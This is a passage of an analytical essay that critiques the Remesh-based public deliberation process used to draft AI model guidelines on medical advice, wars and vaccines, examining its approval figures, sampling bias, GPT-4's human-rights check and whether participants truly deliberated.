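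Those figures are close to the vote on the guidelines, which 78% of participants supported, including 87% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans. The survey asked about a real mandate and found nearly the same support, although nobody had revised its question over several rounds to find common ground, as was done with the guidelines. The comparison is rough, since the survey came two years later and asked about routine childhood vaccines, while some participants in 2023 may have been thinking of Covid shots. But if about two-thirds of Republicans accept a school requirement, it isn't surprising that 72% accept a chatbot that cites its sources and recommends seeing a doctor.

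The test would have been harder if the team had asked people in advance how much they trust vaccines and treated those who distrust them as a segment, because bridging support would then have depended on the people most likely to object. With segments based on party, a Republican who has had every recommended vaccine counts the same as one who has refused them all.

### A ranking borrowed from the medical run

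The ranking of evidence in the clause on trusted sources repeats, almost word for word, the one that doctors had prompted for the medical guidelines. The clause didn't originate in the public's answers in the vaccine run. That run had its own experts, who could have suggested the same order, but the facilitators probably copied the ranking, because both versions contain the unusual phrase "single randomized control studies".

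The clauses on vaccine safety and on related health questions both require the assistant to use "Trusted Sources (defined earlier)", so the borrowed ranking governs three of the 12 clauses, including its own. The safety clause had 86% support and the ranking 73%, so at least 13% of participants supported the safety clause but not the ranking it relies on.

The clause on regular updates may have a similar history. OpenAI reports that it emerged during deliberations in different groups of participants, so the idea could have come up separately each time. The similar wording is harder to explain that way, since all three sets refer to new issues arising and AI's capabilities evolving.

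Reusing a clause can be sensible, because the strengths of a randomized trial are much the same whether it tests a vaccine or a blood pressure drug. Participants in the vaccine run could also still comment on the ranking and vote on it. But the 73% measures approval of a rule that the public was shown, which is weaker evidence for the method than approval of a rule built from the public's own answers. Reusing clauses also makes the three runs less independent than they appear, since a clause that works well or badly in one set of guidelines is likely to do the same in the next.

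### Real common ground or an unsettled dispute

Several clauses offer something to people on both sides of the vaccine debate. For example, someone who suspects drug companies of hiding side effects can support the preference for medical journals without changing their mind, and so can someone who thinks published research shows that vaccines are safe. In practice, the preference may require little compromise from either, because companies publish many of their vaccine trials in the same journals.

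The safety clause is similar. Its title, "Acknowledge Potential Harms from Vaccines", concedes a point skeptics care about, while its text calls for objective data from medical sources. The clause on misleading material rules out both laypeople's opinions and drug advertisements.

On a favorable reading, the guidelines reflect common ground. The team asked how an assistant should inform people, and two parents who disagree about vaccinating their children can still agree that it should link to its sources and leave out advertising. These rules also settle practical questions for a developer. At least one clause got 83% support even though it favors one side. It requires the assistant to explain how vaccines that reach the public have met safety and efficacy standards, which someone who thinks regulators approved the Covid vaccines too hastily would dispute.

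On a more critical reading, the guidelines won agreement by leaving the main dispute undecided. People who argue about vaccines often disagree about whether the medical question is settled. The weakest clause applies only "when medical consensus is absent", but it doesn't specify who decides whether consensus is absent, or how.

Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies have found no link. A voter who trusts those studies would expect the assistant to say no, assuming that the clause on cases without consensus doesn't apply. A voter who believes in the link might expect the same clause to make the assistant present both sides. Both could support the clause, but the developer would have to disappoint one of them. The first dialogue had asked about cases without consensus, and contradictory answers tied at 55%, so the facilitators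 had little agreement to work from.

The guidelines are harder to apply to a conflict that arose after the vote. In 2025, KFF reported that changing federal recommendations on Covid boosters conflicted with guidance from physician organizations. Someone who asks an assistant whether to get a booster needs to know which advice to follow, but the guidelines allow different responses. One developer might have the assistant follow the physicians, because the ranking puts medical societies first and doesn't include government agencies. Another might decide that a conflict between the government and doctors means there is no consensus, and have the assistant present the evidence without a definite answer.

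The ranking omits government agencies, which is an advantage because an agency's reputation can change. Several participants in the first dialogue had wanted the assistant to rely on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Axios reported in October 2025 that trust in the CDC and two other federal health agencies was falling, mainly among Democrats, so a rule that named the CDC in 2023 might have lost some of its supporters by then. However, the ranking doesn't tell an assistant what to do with the CDC's advice.

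The critical reading doesn't easily explain why the clause on lack of consensus came last. If leaving a dispute open were enough to win votes, this clause should have been popular, because it does so most plainly. Some participants may have wanted firm answers from the assistant, perhaps opposite ones. Others may have disliked the phrase about autonomy, or distrusted anything an AI tells them about a controversy.

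The criticism applies better to the 78% approval for the whole set of guidelines. At least 14% of participants supported the set but not this clause, so overall approval is poor evidence that people agree about disputed medical questions. Participants, including most Republicans in the sample, did agree on disclaimers, referrals and named sources. Where people dispute the medical facts, the process produced a clause without finding much common ground.

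Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024) that language models shouldn't replace the fair and transparent procedures societies need to reconcile competing interests and values. This broader objection applies only partly to the vaccine run, where GPT-4 drafted clauses but people selected, revised and voted on them. It applies more strongly if a company treats the vote as resolving the public's disagreement. The company would still have to decide which medical questions count as settled, and participants never voted on a procedure for that.

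The team could have tested the two readings by showing voters a firm answer and a balanced answer to the autism question and asking which one followed the guidelines. If most Democrats and most Republicans had picked the same answer, that would be good evidence that they had agreed on a rule. If they had split, the 64% would mostly reflect different interpretations of the same sentence.

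## How far the approval figures can be trusted

Konya and colleagues' main results are that 75% to 81% of voters supported each set of guidelines and that support was at least 70% to 75% in every demographic segment. Both come from direct votes on the finished text, so errors in Remesh's predictions don't affect them. But they depend on who voted, how the team divided voters into segments, and what options voters had.

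| | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccine information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall support | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Bridging support | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| Lowest segment | Women, Black participants, nonreligious people, and people with a high-school education or less | Religious people who aren't Christian | Republicans |
| Highest minus lowest segment | 11 points | 11 points | 15 points |

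The 19 segments are five age groups, two genders, and three categories each for religion, race, education and political party. The team drew the categories so that every segment had at least 100 people.

### Sampling error

Another random sample of Americans would have given slightly different percentages. If p is the measured support and n is the number of voters, the usual 95% margin of error is

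margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 900 people finished each final session, so the margin of error for overall support is about three points. For the 250 or so Republicans in the vaccine run, the margin is between five and six points. For a segment of 100 people it is about nine, so a measured 70% could reflect true support anywhere from 61% to 79%.

The margins of error also limit comparisons between the runs. Chance alone would not easily produce the six-point gap between the war and medical guidelines, but the vaccine guidelines, at 78%, are too close to both to rank.

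These margins assume that the team drew its voters at random from the population, but people on Prolific sign up for studies themselves. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' association AAPOR, warns that the margin of sampling error doesn't apply to such opt-in samples. The formula still gives a rough idea of how much the figures could vary by chance, but it leaves out any error caused by differences between Prolific users and the wider population.

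### Why the lowest figure is probably too low

Bridging support tends to come out too low for the same reason as bridging agreement, though its errors come from sampling rather than predicted votes. The lowest of the 19 measurements can't be higher than the measurement for the segment with the lowest true support. That measurement is right on average, so the reported minimum is on average at or below the true one.

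The same problem occurs in research on whether AI models work equally well for different groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that common measures, such as the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, exaggerate the real differences, especially when some groups are small. In one real dataset, some differences between groups were no longer statistically significant after a correction.

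If every segment's true support had matched the overall figure, sampling error would still have brought the lowest of the 19 measurements down to about 70% in the medical run, 76% in the war run and 73% in the vaccine run, by a rough calculation from the segment sizes. The reported minimums are 70%, 75% and 72%. Taken alone, they are no evidence that any group liked the guidelines less than the rest.

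The full set of segment figures gives a better idea of the real differences. Lum and colleagues show that the measured variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so subtracting the sampling variance gives an estimate of the true variance. After allowing for people who belong to several segments, chance accounts for about half of the measured variance between segments in the medical run, three-quarters in the war run and a little over a third in the vaccine run.

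The 75% approval for the war guidelines is the figure most likely to be too low, because it comes from only about 110 people. The 70% for the medical guidelines is more reliable, because three of the four segments at that level had more than 350 members each.

Sampling error probably made the team's claim about the lowest segment slightly too modest. The choice of segments could have made it too strong, since bridging support covers only the groups the team decided to measure.

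### Who took part

The samples were close to the US population in gender, age and party, but not in several other respects.

| | The three samples | Population benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 7% | 19% |
| High school as highest education | 49–52% | 28% |
| Protestant | 31–32% | 46% |
| No religion | 39–41% | 24% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 24–26% | 52% |

Each final session had only about 60 Hispanic participants, too few for a segment of their own. Prolific's recruitment rules help explain this. According to Prolific, its representative samples match the population on age, sex and either ethnicity or political affiliation. The ethnic categories are White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other, so no quota ensures that enough Hispanic people take part.

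The education gap may come partly from the team's answer categories, which went from "high school or GED" to "college/bachelors degree" with no option for people who started college but didn't finish. Many of them may have chosen high school. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, a comparison of two survey samples from late 2024, supports this explanation. In its Prolific sample, 31% of people had only a high-school diploma and another 17% had some college or a two-year degree. The total, 48%, is close to the team's share for high school alone.

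Correcting for these traits would hardly change the results. Reweighting the medical vote to match the benchmark for religion raises support by one or two points, because Christians liked the guidelines more than nonreligious people did. Reweighting for education raises it by about as much, and reweighting for race barely changes it. These corrections assume that the few Hispanic participants, whose views the team didn't report separately, were typical of the broader "other" racial category.

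About 10% of the people recruited didn't finish their session. If all of them would have withheld support, the three overall figures would fall to about 68%, 73% and 70%. That is an extreme assumption, but people who dislike a policy may be somewhat more likely to quit a session about it.

Opt-in samples also have less visible problems. Pew Research Center (2023), a US polling organization, compared survey results with government statistics on 28 subjects, including voting and health. The average error for online opt-in samples was twice that for panels recruited at random. Part of the error comes from people who click through surveys for the money. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* describes how they tend to answer "yes" to yes/no questions whatever the topic, and often claim to be young or Hispanic.

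Participants who approved everything without reading it would inflate support for any policy, but the segment figures show no consistent sign of this. People aged 18 to 24 were the most supportive segment in the war run, at 86%, but were below average in the medical run, at 72%. Prolific also has a good reputation for data quality. Even if 5% of the medical sample had approved everything without reading it, support among the rest would still have been about 74%.

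### Support among people worried about AI

Correcting for participants' attitudes to AI changes the figures much more. Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Konya and colleagues compared their participants' attitudes with Pew's 2023 results and, for the medical run, reported how each attitude group voted.

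| Attitude to AI | Medical sample | Pew, 2023 | Support | Unsure | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 31% | 10% | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 43% | 36% | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| More concerned than excited | 26% | 52% | 54% | 19% | 27% |

The sample had three times as many enthusiasts as the country and half as many worried people. Giving each group its national share changes the estimate of support to

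(10 × 87 + 36 × 78 + 52 × 54) / 98 ≈ 66%

The divisor is 98 because 2% of Pew's respondents didn't answer. Support falls from 75% to about 66%, with a margin of error of about four points from sampling alone. Opposition rises from 12% to 18%, and the unsure share from 13% to 16%. The paper estimates that true support could be as much as ten points below the measured figure, which matches the calculation if Pew's nonrespondents are counted as not in support.

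The correction still gives 66% with more recent data. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June 2026 that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, so the high support among the youngest voters for the war and vaccine guidelines may be out of date.

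Konya and colleagues list three assumptions behind their estimate: Pew's figures are accurate, attitudes have not changed since Pew measured them, and excitement about AI is the only trait that needs correcting. The second assumption looks reasonable because the national figures are stable. The estimate also depends on worried people on Prolific resembling worried people elsewhere, which is doubtful. Someone who dislikes AI enough to avoid it is unlikely to sign up for an online session about chatbots, and would probably be less supportive than the worried people who did.

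The 2024 comparison gives some evidence of such hidden differences. In it, 1,510 people on Prolific and 1,099 people from Ipsos and other survey panels answered the same questions. On Prolific, 64% had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% in the other sample. The Prolific group saw less risk in AI, and 57% of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the others. Neither demographics nor experience with AI reliably explained the differences in attitude. The commercial panels aren't a perfect benchmark, but the comparison suggests that reweighting on a few known traits can't fully correct a Prolific sample.

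The correction could also be too large if the team's question was worded differently from Pew's, because some of the gap in attitudes could then come from the wording. The paper describes its participants as more excited about "the future of AI", while Pew asks about the increased use of AI in daily life.

The paper breaks down support by participants' attitudes only for the medical guidelines. If attitudes affected support as much in the other runs, support would fall to about 72% for the war guidelines and just under 70% for the vaccine guidelines. The actual drops may be smaller, because Konya and colleagues call the medical run the most skewed case. All three sets would probably keep majority support, but by a smaller margin than in the published figures.

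About 230 people in the medical session were more concerned than excited about AI, a larger group than several of the 19 segments. If the team had counted them as a segment, bridging support for the medical guidelines would have been 54% instead of 70%. The 54% matters at least as much as the corrected total because this group makes up half the country. Some of its members may not want chatbots to discuss medicine at all, in which case better wording would not have won them over.

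### The people who opposed any restriction

The published table shows how people worried about AI voted, but it has no row for the small group in every session who opposed any restriction on what an assistant may answer. They were probably spread across most of the 19 segments, none of which represented them.

Suppose 8% of the people in every segment reject all restrictions, and everyone else supports a policy that contains some. Bridging support is then 92%, which looks like near-unanimous agreement across society, although the people who reject all restrictions oppose the policy completely.

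The published votes don't show how many people in the medical run rejected restrictions on AI. About 12% of voters opposed the guidelines, but some of them may have found the rules too strict and others too lax. More than half of the opponents were more concerned than excited about AI. If people who reject restrictions are mostly AI enthusiasts, they were a minority of the opposition. But some people who worry about AI may also reject restrictions, because their worry is that companies decide what it is allowed to tell people.

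Segments based on voting patterns could give people who reject almost any restriction their own approval figure. That figure would be close to zero for any policy that restricted anything, even one that only barred instructions for making explosives. Under the strict minimum rule, a few percent of the public could therefore make every such policy look like a failure. The team's more general formula could give small groups less weight, but someone would have to choose that weight.

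According to OpenAI, another funded team, Inclusive.AI, tried to measure how strongly people felt by letting them distribute voting tokens across many statements and put more on the ones they cared about most. The team found that people see a voting method as fairer and more democratic when it shows strength of feeling and gives everyone an equal say. A yes, no or unsure vote gives the same weight to mild approval and firm rejection. Tokens would have shown whether opponents of restrictions cared more than the majority, but not how much that should count.

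### Approval with no alternative

Each final voter judged only one set of guidelines. The vote therefore measured whether people found the guidelines acceptable, not whether they preferred them to an alternative. For example, the medical guidelines could get approval from 75 of 100 voters even if 70 of those 75 would prefer a version that lets the assistant name the most likely cause of a symptom.

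The obvious comparisons for the guidelines were whatever rules ChatGPT already followed and a set drafted by GPT-4 without public input. If either had also won 75% approval, the process might still have been valuable for giving the public a say, but the approval figure would not be evidence that it had produced better rules. The team could have tested this without recruiting more people by showing one of these other sets to a randomly chosen half of the final voters. With about 450 people in each half, a difference of six points or more would have been unlikely to arise by chance.

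Asking people whether they support a single proposal also tends to invite agreement. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* says that some people, more often those with less education, lean toward agreeing with any statement they see, and it recommends offering a choice between alternative statements. In the medical run, though, people with a high-school education or less were 11 points less supportive than people with a college or bachelor's degree. A habit of agreeing can't explain that gap and may have made it look smaller.

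Support can also change when a question includes a drawback. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew that they favored military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. When Pew added to the question that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% were in favor. The rule against giving a diagnosis also has a drawback, since a worried user won't learn which explanation is most likely. At OpenAI's September demonstration day, another funded team said that an organizer's wording of a yes/no question sets the threshold for what counts as approval.

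Before voting, the final voters read the citizens' statement, which gave reasons for and against the guidelines. This makes the 75% a better measure of considered opinion than a quick poll. But the figure depends on which arguments the facilitators selected. Reasons that most people agree with may also leave out an objection that matters intensely to a few people, such as that no question should be off limits.

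Voters also learned how the team had developed the policy. Some may have supported the guidelines partly because they knew that experts and members of the public had shaped them, which is a sensible reason to trust a policy but not a judgment of the text. Voters then voted on every clause before the final vote on the whole set, and support for the set was higher after the clause votes than before. People who read the same rules in a news story, without this preparation, could react quite differently.

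### The comparison with human rights

GPT-4's check of the guidelines against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights doesn't depend on voters. The declaration has 30 articles, so if GPT-4 compared each clause with each article once, the check covered 330 clause-article pairs for the medical guidelines, 450 for the war guidelines and 360 for the vaccine guidelines.

| | Consistent | Neutral | Conflicting |
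|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 13% | 87% | 0% |
| Wars and conflicts | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| Vaccine information | 15% | 85% | 0% |

The war guidelines' higher share of consistent pairs doesn't mean they respect human rights more. They deal with violence, privacy and law, which the declaration also covers, while few of its articles relate to ranking medical evidence. In its results table, the paper labels the middle category "unrelated", which is probably a better description than "neutral".

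Zero conflicts is reassuring only if GPT-4 would have noticed a conflict. Suppose it detects each real conflict with probability d, independently of the others. If the guidelines contain k conflicts, the chance that it finds none is

(1 − d)^k

If the guidelines contained two conflicts and GPT-4 had an independent 50% chance of detecting each, it would find neither 25% of the time. With three conflicts and a 20% chance of detecting each, it would find none about half the time. Konya and colleagues report no test of GPT-4's accuracy at this task, so its detection rate is unknown.

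Research on related tasks suggests that a language model can miss a substantial share of contradictions. *LegalWiz* (2025) tested detectors on legal documents to which AI agents had added contradictions. A language model acting as a judge found 76.3% of the contradictions within a single document, and about a quarter of the contradictions it reported were not real. Combining it with a classifier specialized in detecting whether one sentence contradicts another gave better results than either alone, with 92% accuracy. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) looked for contradictions in real privacy policies and found that no single combination of model and prompt caught all the true ones.

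Both studies looked for statements that contradict each other, but a conflict with a human right is often harder to identify. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information through any media. Under the war guidelines, an assistant should decline requests for classified information and avoid social media as a source. Both clauses seem to be in some tension with Article 19 when it is read alone, but Article 29 allows limits on rights for purposes such as public order and respect for the rights of others. The declaration also sets standards for how societies treat people, not for what one company's chatbot must answer.

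A human rights lawyer might well conclude that neither clause is a violation, but only after weighing several articles together. A check that compares one clause with one article at a time can't easily do that. The people who opposed all restrictions were making something close to an Article 19 argument, and there is no sign in GPT-4's labels that the check gave it serious weight.

The team could have measured GPT-4's detection rate by adding clauses that clearly violate a right, such as one telling the assistant to withhold news of a war from users of a particular religion. To find out how many conflicts GPT-4 missed, the team could also have added subtler violations and asked lawyers to label a sample of the pairs.

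## Whether participants deliberated or were polled

Konya and colleagues describe their sessions as deliberation. Their claim that the guidelines reflect "informed public will" depends on whether participants did deliberate, rather than only report opinions they already held, as they would in an opinion poll.

### Views before and after

Deliberation should sometimes change people's minds, so the team asked some participants the same question twice. In the first and second dialogues, it asked before and after the session whether the public has useful insight into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. In the third, it asked whether participants supported the guidelines before and after they voted on the individual clauses. The share who said yes rose each time, though the paper shows the size of the increases only in a chart. The authors call the results "basic evidence" that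 deliberation had shifted people's views.

The first question is about the public's competence, not about medicine, war or vaccines. Participants who have just read sensible answers from strangers have good reason to think better of the public, so the increase may reflect real learning. But they have also just spent a session giving opinions, and may not want to conclude that it was a waste of time. OpenAI reports the same effect for Deliberation at Scale, another funded team, so taking part in almost any exercise of this kind may be enough to produce it.

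The second question is closer to the issue, but between the two times it was asked, participants voted on clauses and did not exchange views with other people. Someone who has approved ten of eleven clauses would find it awkward to reject the whole set. Considering each clause separately could also have helped people understand what they were supporting. Either effect would raise support, but only the improved understanding resembles deliberation.

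### What a control group would have added

People often give a different answer when asked a question again. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports on text discussions among 1,173 Americans from Prolific, the site the Remesh team also used. Before any discussion, one set of participants gave their opinion of a policy, watched an unrelated seven-minute video and gave their opinion again. 17.4% of them changed their answer on a seven-point scale, and 6.4% moved between supporting the policy, opposing it and being neutral.

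Random changes like these go in both directions, so they can't easily explain the Remesh results. If the team asked its first question in all six of the first and second dialogues, the share saying yes would rise in all six by chance about once in 64 tries. Something probably pushed the answers upward, but without a control group it is impossible to tell whether that was the deliberation, the teaching material, a wish to please the organizers or the repeated question.

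Taking the same survey twice can by itself make a group's answers more similar. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two deliberative polls, events in which a representative sample answers a survey, learns about an issue, discusses it in small groups and answers the survey again. Control groups took the survey twice and did nothing else. In the 2022 poll, on rules for virtual worlds, disagreement within the control group grew on only two of 71 questions. On the typical question, the variance of answers fell 6.8% in the control group and 4.0% among the people who deliberated. Without the control group, the researchers might have concluded that discussion had brought people together.

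Asking the same question twice in one session creates further problems. Participants remember their first answer, and some will repeat it to seem consistent, which hides real change. Others may take the second asking as a hint that they should have changed their minds. Two answers from the same session also can't show whether a change lasted until the next day. This matters here because OpenAI says many of the funded teams found that public opinion shifted even from one day to the next.

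The team spent $6 to $8 to recruit each participant. At that rate, a control group of 250 people who answered the same question twice, with no session in between, would have cost at most $2,000.

### What participants thought of it

At the end of each dialogue, participants read a short description of the whole process and rated three statements about it. This table gives the percentage who agreed.

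| Statement, in summary | First dialogue | Second dialogue | Third dialogue | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experience was enjoyable or meaningful | 85% | 87% | 89% | 87% |
| I would trust this process to create a policy that reflects informed public consensus | 69% | 76% | 82% | 75% |
| My contributions will be used appropriately | 78% | 77% | 82% | 79% |

The overall figures appear to give the three kinds of dialogue equal weight. The third kind had about 3,000 of the 4,700 recruits, so weighting every participant equally would raise the trust figure to about 79%.

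Trust was 13 points higher in the third dialogue than in the first, but each dialogue had its own sample, so this doesn't mean that anyone's trust grew. People in the first dialogue were judging a plan, while people in the third saw the finished guidelines. Trust was also lowest in the sessions with the most exchange of views and highest in those that consisted mostly of voting, so more deliberation probably doesn't explain the difference.

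The ratings are good but are weak evidence of deliberation, since people can also enjoy a well-designed survey. The first statement combines two questions, because a session can be pleasant without being meaningful. About 10% of recruits didn't finish, so most of them probably never reached the statements. If they had all disagreed, the 87% would have been about 78% and the 75% about 68%.

The ratings also can't confirm OpenAI's report that mixing AI with human decisions kept the public's trust in the process, because no group rated a version run entirely by AI or entirely by people. Konya and colleagues reproduce the description that participants read in the second dialogue on wars. The organizers wrote that "we identified points of consensus and created an initial policy" and that experts then refined it, but they didn't mention GPT-4. Unless these participants learned about GPT-4 earlier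 in the session, they were rating a process that sounded entirely human. Some would probably have wanted to know, since OpenAI reported in its summary of the grant program that some participants felt nervous about AI's role in writing policy and asked for transparency about it.

### The case for calling it deliberation

The authors argue that learning about an issue, writing down one's views and judging other people's views amount to deliberation, and that Remesh lets hundreds of people do this at the same time.

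In a pretest whose data the team published, one question asked people to recall a time when somebody who knew more than they did had withheld information or refused a request. One participant described a nurse who wouldn't share information about their mother's surgery. Another was grateful to a doctor who had refused them a procedure they didn't need. Someone who reads both stories before deciding when an AI should refuse a request has more to think about than the usual survey respondent. Such stories are less suited to voting. For example, Remesh estimated 67% agreement with an anecdote about parents keeping Christmas presents secret, but it isn't clear what agreeing with it would mean.

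Konya and colleagues concede two weaknesses. The first is that contact is impersonal, because participants never interact directly or get to know one another. They say this is intentional and reduces bias, and it does stop a confident speaker from dominating the group. The second is that everyone receives the same teaching, which has to be short, so the process suits only issues that the public can learn about quickly. They suggest longer sessions in which experts answer questions, or chatbots that teach each person individually, provided someone can keep the chatbots from making things up. They also note that many decision-making processes in regular use have far more limitations. That is a good reason to use the method, but it doesn't show whether the method is deliberative.

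Participants can't reply to one another in this impersonal format, a consequence the paper doesn't discuss. Someone who writes that an assistant should never discuss vaccines may learn that 30% of the group agrees, but not why the other 70% doesn't. They can't defend their view, and nobody can ask what they meant. Participants also write each answer before reading anyone else's, so what they learn from others can affect only their later answers. *‘Generative CI’ through Collective Response Systems* (Ovadya, 2023) had described what such tools offer more modestly, as "focused simultaneous communication at scale."

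The authors' description fits the first dialogue best, since it comes closest to deliberation. The second was more like a feedback survey on a draft, and the third was a vote after some reading. The 75–81% support comes entirely from the third, so it is the result of an informed poll even if the first dialogue was a deliberation.

### Compass or decision

Manon Revel, of Harvard and Meta, and Théophile Pénigaud, of Yale, are more skeptical. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), they argue that Remesh rests on two assumptions. The first is that a table of votes, most of them predicted, can capture what a group wants. The second, which they call the bridging hypothesis, is that a statement represents a group if people who otherwise have little in common support it.

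They test the second assumption with an extreme case. In it, 100 Republicans all agree with one another, 100 Democrats do the same, and the parties have nothing in common, except that one Republican and one Democrat happen to agree on some further point. A bridging method would pick out that point as common ground. So would the measure that Konya and colleagues used, because the point has 1% support in its less favorable party, while each party's own favorites have 0% in the other. Such a clause would never have survived the team's final vote, and the answers the team actually selected had much broader support. But the case shows that a top rank for bridging doesn't establish that people agree.

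Revel and Pénigaud also ask whether a tool is a mirror, meaning that it gives the public a picture of itself, and whether it is reflective, meaning that it gets people to examine their own views in light of other people's. They judge deliberative polling to be both. They class Remesh, Polis and Community Notes (the fact-checking system on X) as mirrors only, because participants engage with one another only minimally, by voting.

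That verdict is somewhat too harsh for the first dialogue. Their account of Remesh leaves out the teaching and the questions about trade-offs, which are the most reflective parts of the 2023 process. They also aren't fully consistent, since they call the opinions the tools collect "reflective" in the heading of their section on these three tools. They favor their own alternative, the AI Reflector, in which a chatbot questions each person about their views before a language model summarizes everyone's.

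Their case against binding use is stronger. They hold that a group has no single will for a method to discover, because equally reasonable methods can give different answers. In one of their examples, seven people rank three options:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

If the option with the most first choices wins, A wins with four of seven. If each first choice earns two points and each second choice one, B wins nine to eight. The preferences are the same in both cases, so the counting rule decides the winner. Konya and colleagues chose a counting rule when they ranked answers by their support in the least favorable segment.

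Revel and Pénigaud therefore want people to treat the results as a compass for where a society might go, and never as a decision. They add that citizens can consent to a decision only if they understand how it came about, and that someone must take responsibility for it, which a language model can't do. They also worry that people would defer to a system they believed to be smarter than themselves.

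These last objections apply more to GPT-4's drafting than to the final vote. Anyone can understand a vote count, and the authors rate Remesh as interpretable. Even so, a clear count among 1,000 paid volunteers wouldn't give them the authority to bind everyone else. Used as a compass, the count can put pressure on a company that remains answerable for its own rules, which is roughly the position OpenAI took when it declined to be bound. Revel and Pénigaud acknowledge that leaders may misuse a compass too, by citing the results to justify what they already wanted to do.

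### Deliberative polling as a standard

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider an issue. One of the two polls that Goyal and colleagues studied is a close comparison because it took place in 2023 and dealt with generative AI.

| | The Remesh process | The 2023 deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
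| Participants | About 4,700 in three runs | 1,529, plus 1,094 controls |
| Countries | One | Four |
| Contact | Written answers and votes | Spoken discussion in small groups |
| Learning | Short teaching material | Balanced briefing and expert panels |
| Sessions per person | One | Up to four |
| Control group | No | Yes |
| Result | Guidelines based partly on participants' own proposals | Answers to 44 set questions |

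The deliberative poll does better on most of these points. Its participants talked to one another, and each group wrote and ranked questions for the experts. Remesh does better on the last row because its participants can propose a rule that nobody on the team had thought of, whereas people in a deliberative poll can change their minds only about options that the organizers chose.

Deliberation had a small but measurable effect in the 2023 poll. Goyal and colleagues measured how often two people swapped places between the surveys, with the one who had been more in favor of a proposal becoming the one less in favor. Their median figures work out to about 34% of pairs among the people who deliberated and 31% among the controls, so most of the swaps would have happened without deliberation. If several sessions of discussion add only this much, a single session of reading and voting may add very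 little, and the team couldn't have isolated that effect with its before-and-after questions.

Other evidence is more encouraging for online methods. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a trial in Finland that randomly assigned people to discuss an issue in person, by video with a human moderator, or on a platform with no human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A later audio-only trial in Nepal mostly confirmed this. Online formats also avoid the practical difficulty of holding large face-to-face deliberations. Fishkin and Bruce Ackerman once proposed a "Deliberation Day" on which the whole country would meet in small groups before an election. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes such face-to-face events as a massive undertaking that would probably require legislation.

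In both trials, however, participants could talk to each other. A third event that Goyal and colleagues analyzed, held with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions in 2021, offers some evidence about people who only listen. The more support speakers in a group expressed for a proposal, the further the group moved toward it. Participants who had said nothing about the proposal moved too, by about three-quarters as much. If listening can change minds, perhaps reading can too. But the link was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples and anecdotes, and answers typed in a minute or two on Remesh have little room for those. This event had no control group, and the researchers caution that they can't infer causes from it.

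Repeating a vote during a process can also help show which part changes people's minds. The British innovation foundation Nesta asked participants to divide points among ways of funding political parties, and repeated the vote at several stages. Public funding got 13% of the points at first and 14% after expert videos and small-group discussion. It rose to 22% only after participants saw how other democracies fund their parties. The Remesh team asked its question only at the start and end of a session, so it couldn't trace even a real change of mind to the teaching, the other answers or the act of writing.

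The experiment by Li and colleagues is the closest of these to Remesh, because strangers exchanged anonymous text messages in a session of about half an hour. They worked in groups of three and could reply to one another. Participants who watched the unrelated video changed their answers by an average of 0.24 points on the seven-point scale during the video and 0.70 points during the discussion that followed. Some of the 0.70 must again come from repeating the question, and every group had a discussion, so none could serve as a comparison. Still, the difference suggests that a short text exchange can change people's opinions.

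The researchers also tested two ways of preparing for the discussion. Some participants spent seven minutes writing about their own view, its gaps and the other side's likely reasons. This didn't detectably improve the discussion, which a language model scored for qualities such as justification and respect. It also left people's positions slightly more extreme than watching the video did. Others spent the seven minutes answering similar questions from a chatbot. About 62% of their groups scored above the typical video group, although the benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed. On Remesh, people also write alone before they see any other view. The harm from writing alone was small in this experiment and may not occur with answers of a sentence or two, but the results give no reason to think that typing an opinion is itself deliberation.

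None of these experiments tested Remesh. A team could test it by giving everyone the same teaching material and questions, but letting only a randomly chosen half read and vote on other people's answers. If both halves proposed and supported the same rules, the exchange of views would have added nothing, and it would be more accurate to call the process a poll.

A large difference between the halves would support the authors but also complicate their claim to represent the public. Revel and Pénigaud point out that a deliberative poll describes a hypothetical public that has had time to learn and discuss. The more a session changes its participants, the less they resemble the assistant's users, most of whom will never attend a session.

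## The same method among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, two designers of the 2023 process, Konya and Schirch, took part in a project that used a version of it with Israelis and Palestinians. Their partner was the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society groups in the region. Participants used Remesh to write answers and vote, GPT-4 models turned the answers into short statements, and participants voted on those statements. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues report that all ten published statements had at least 84% agreement on every side.

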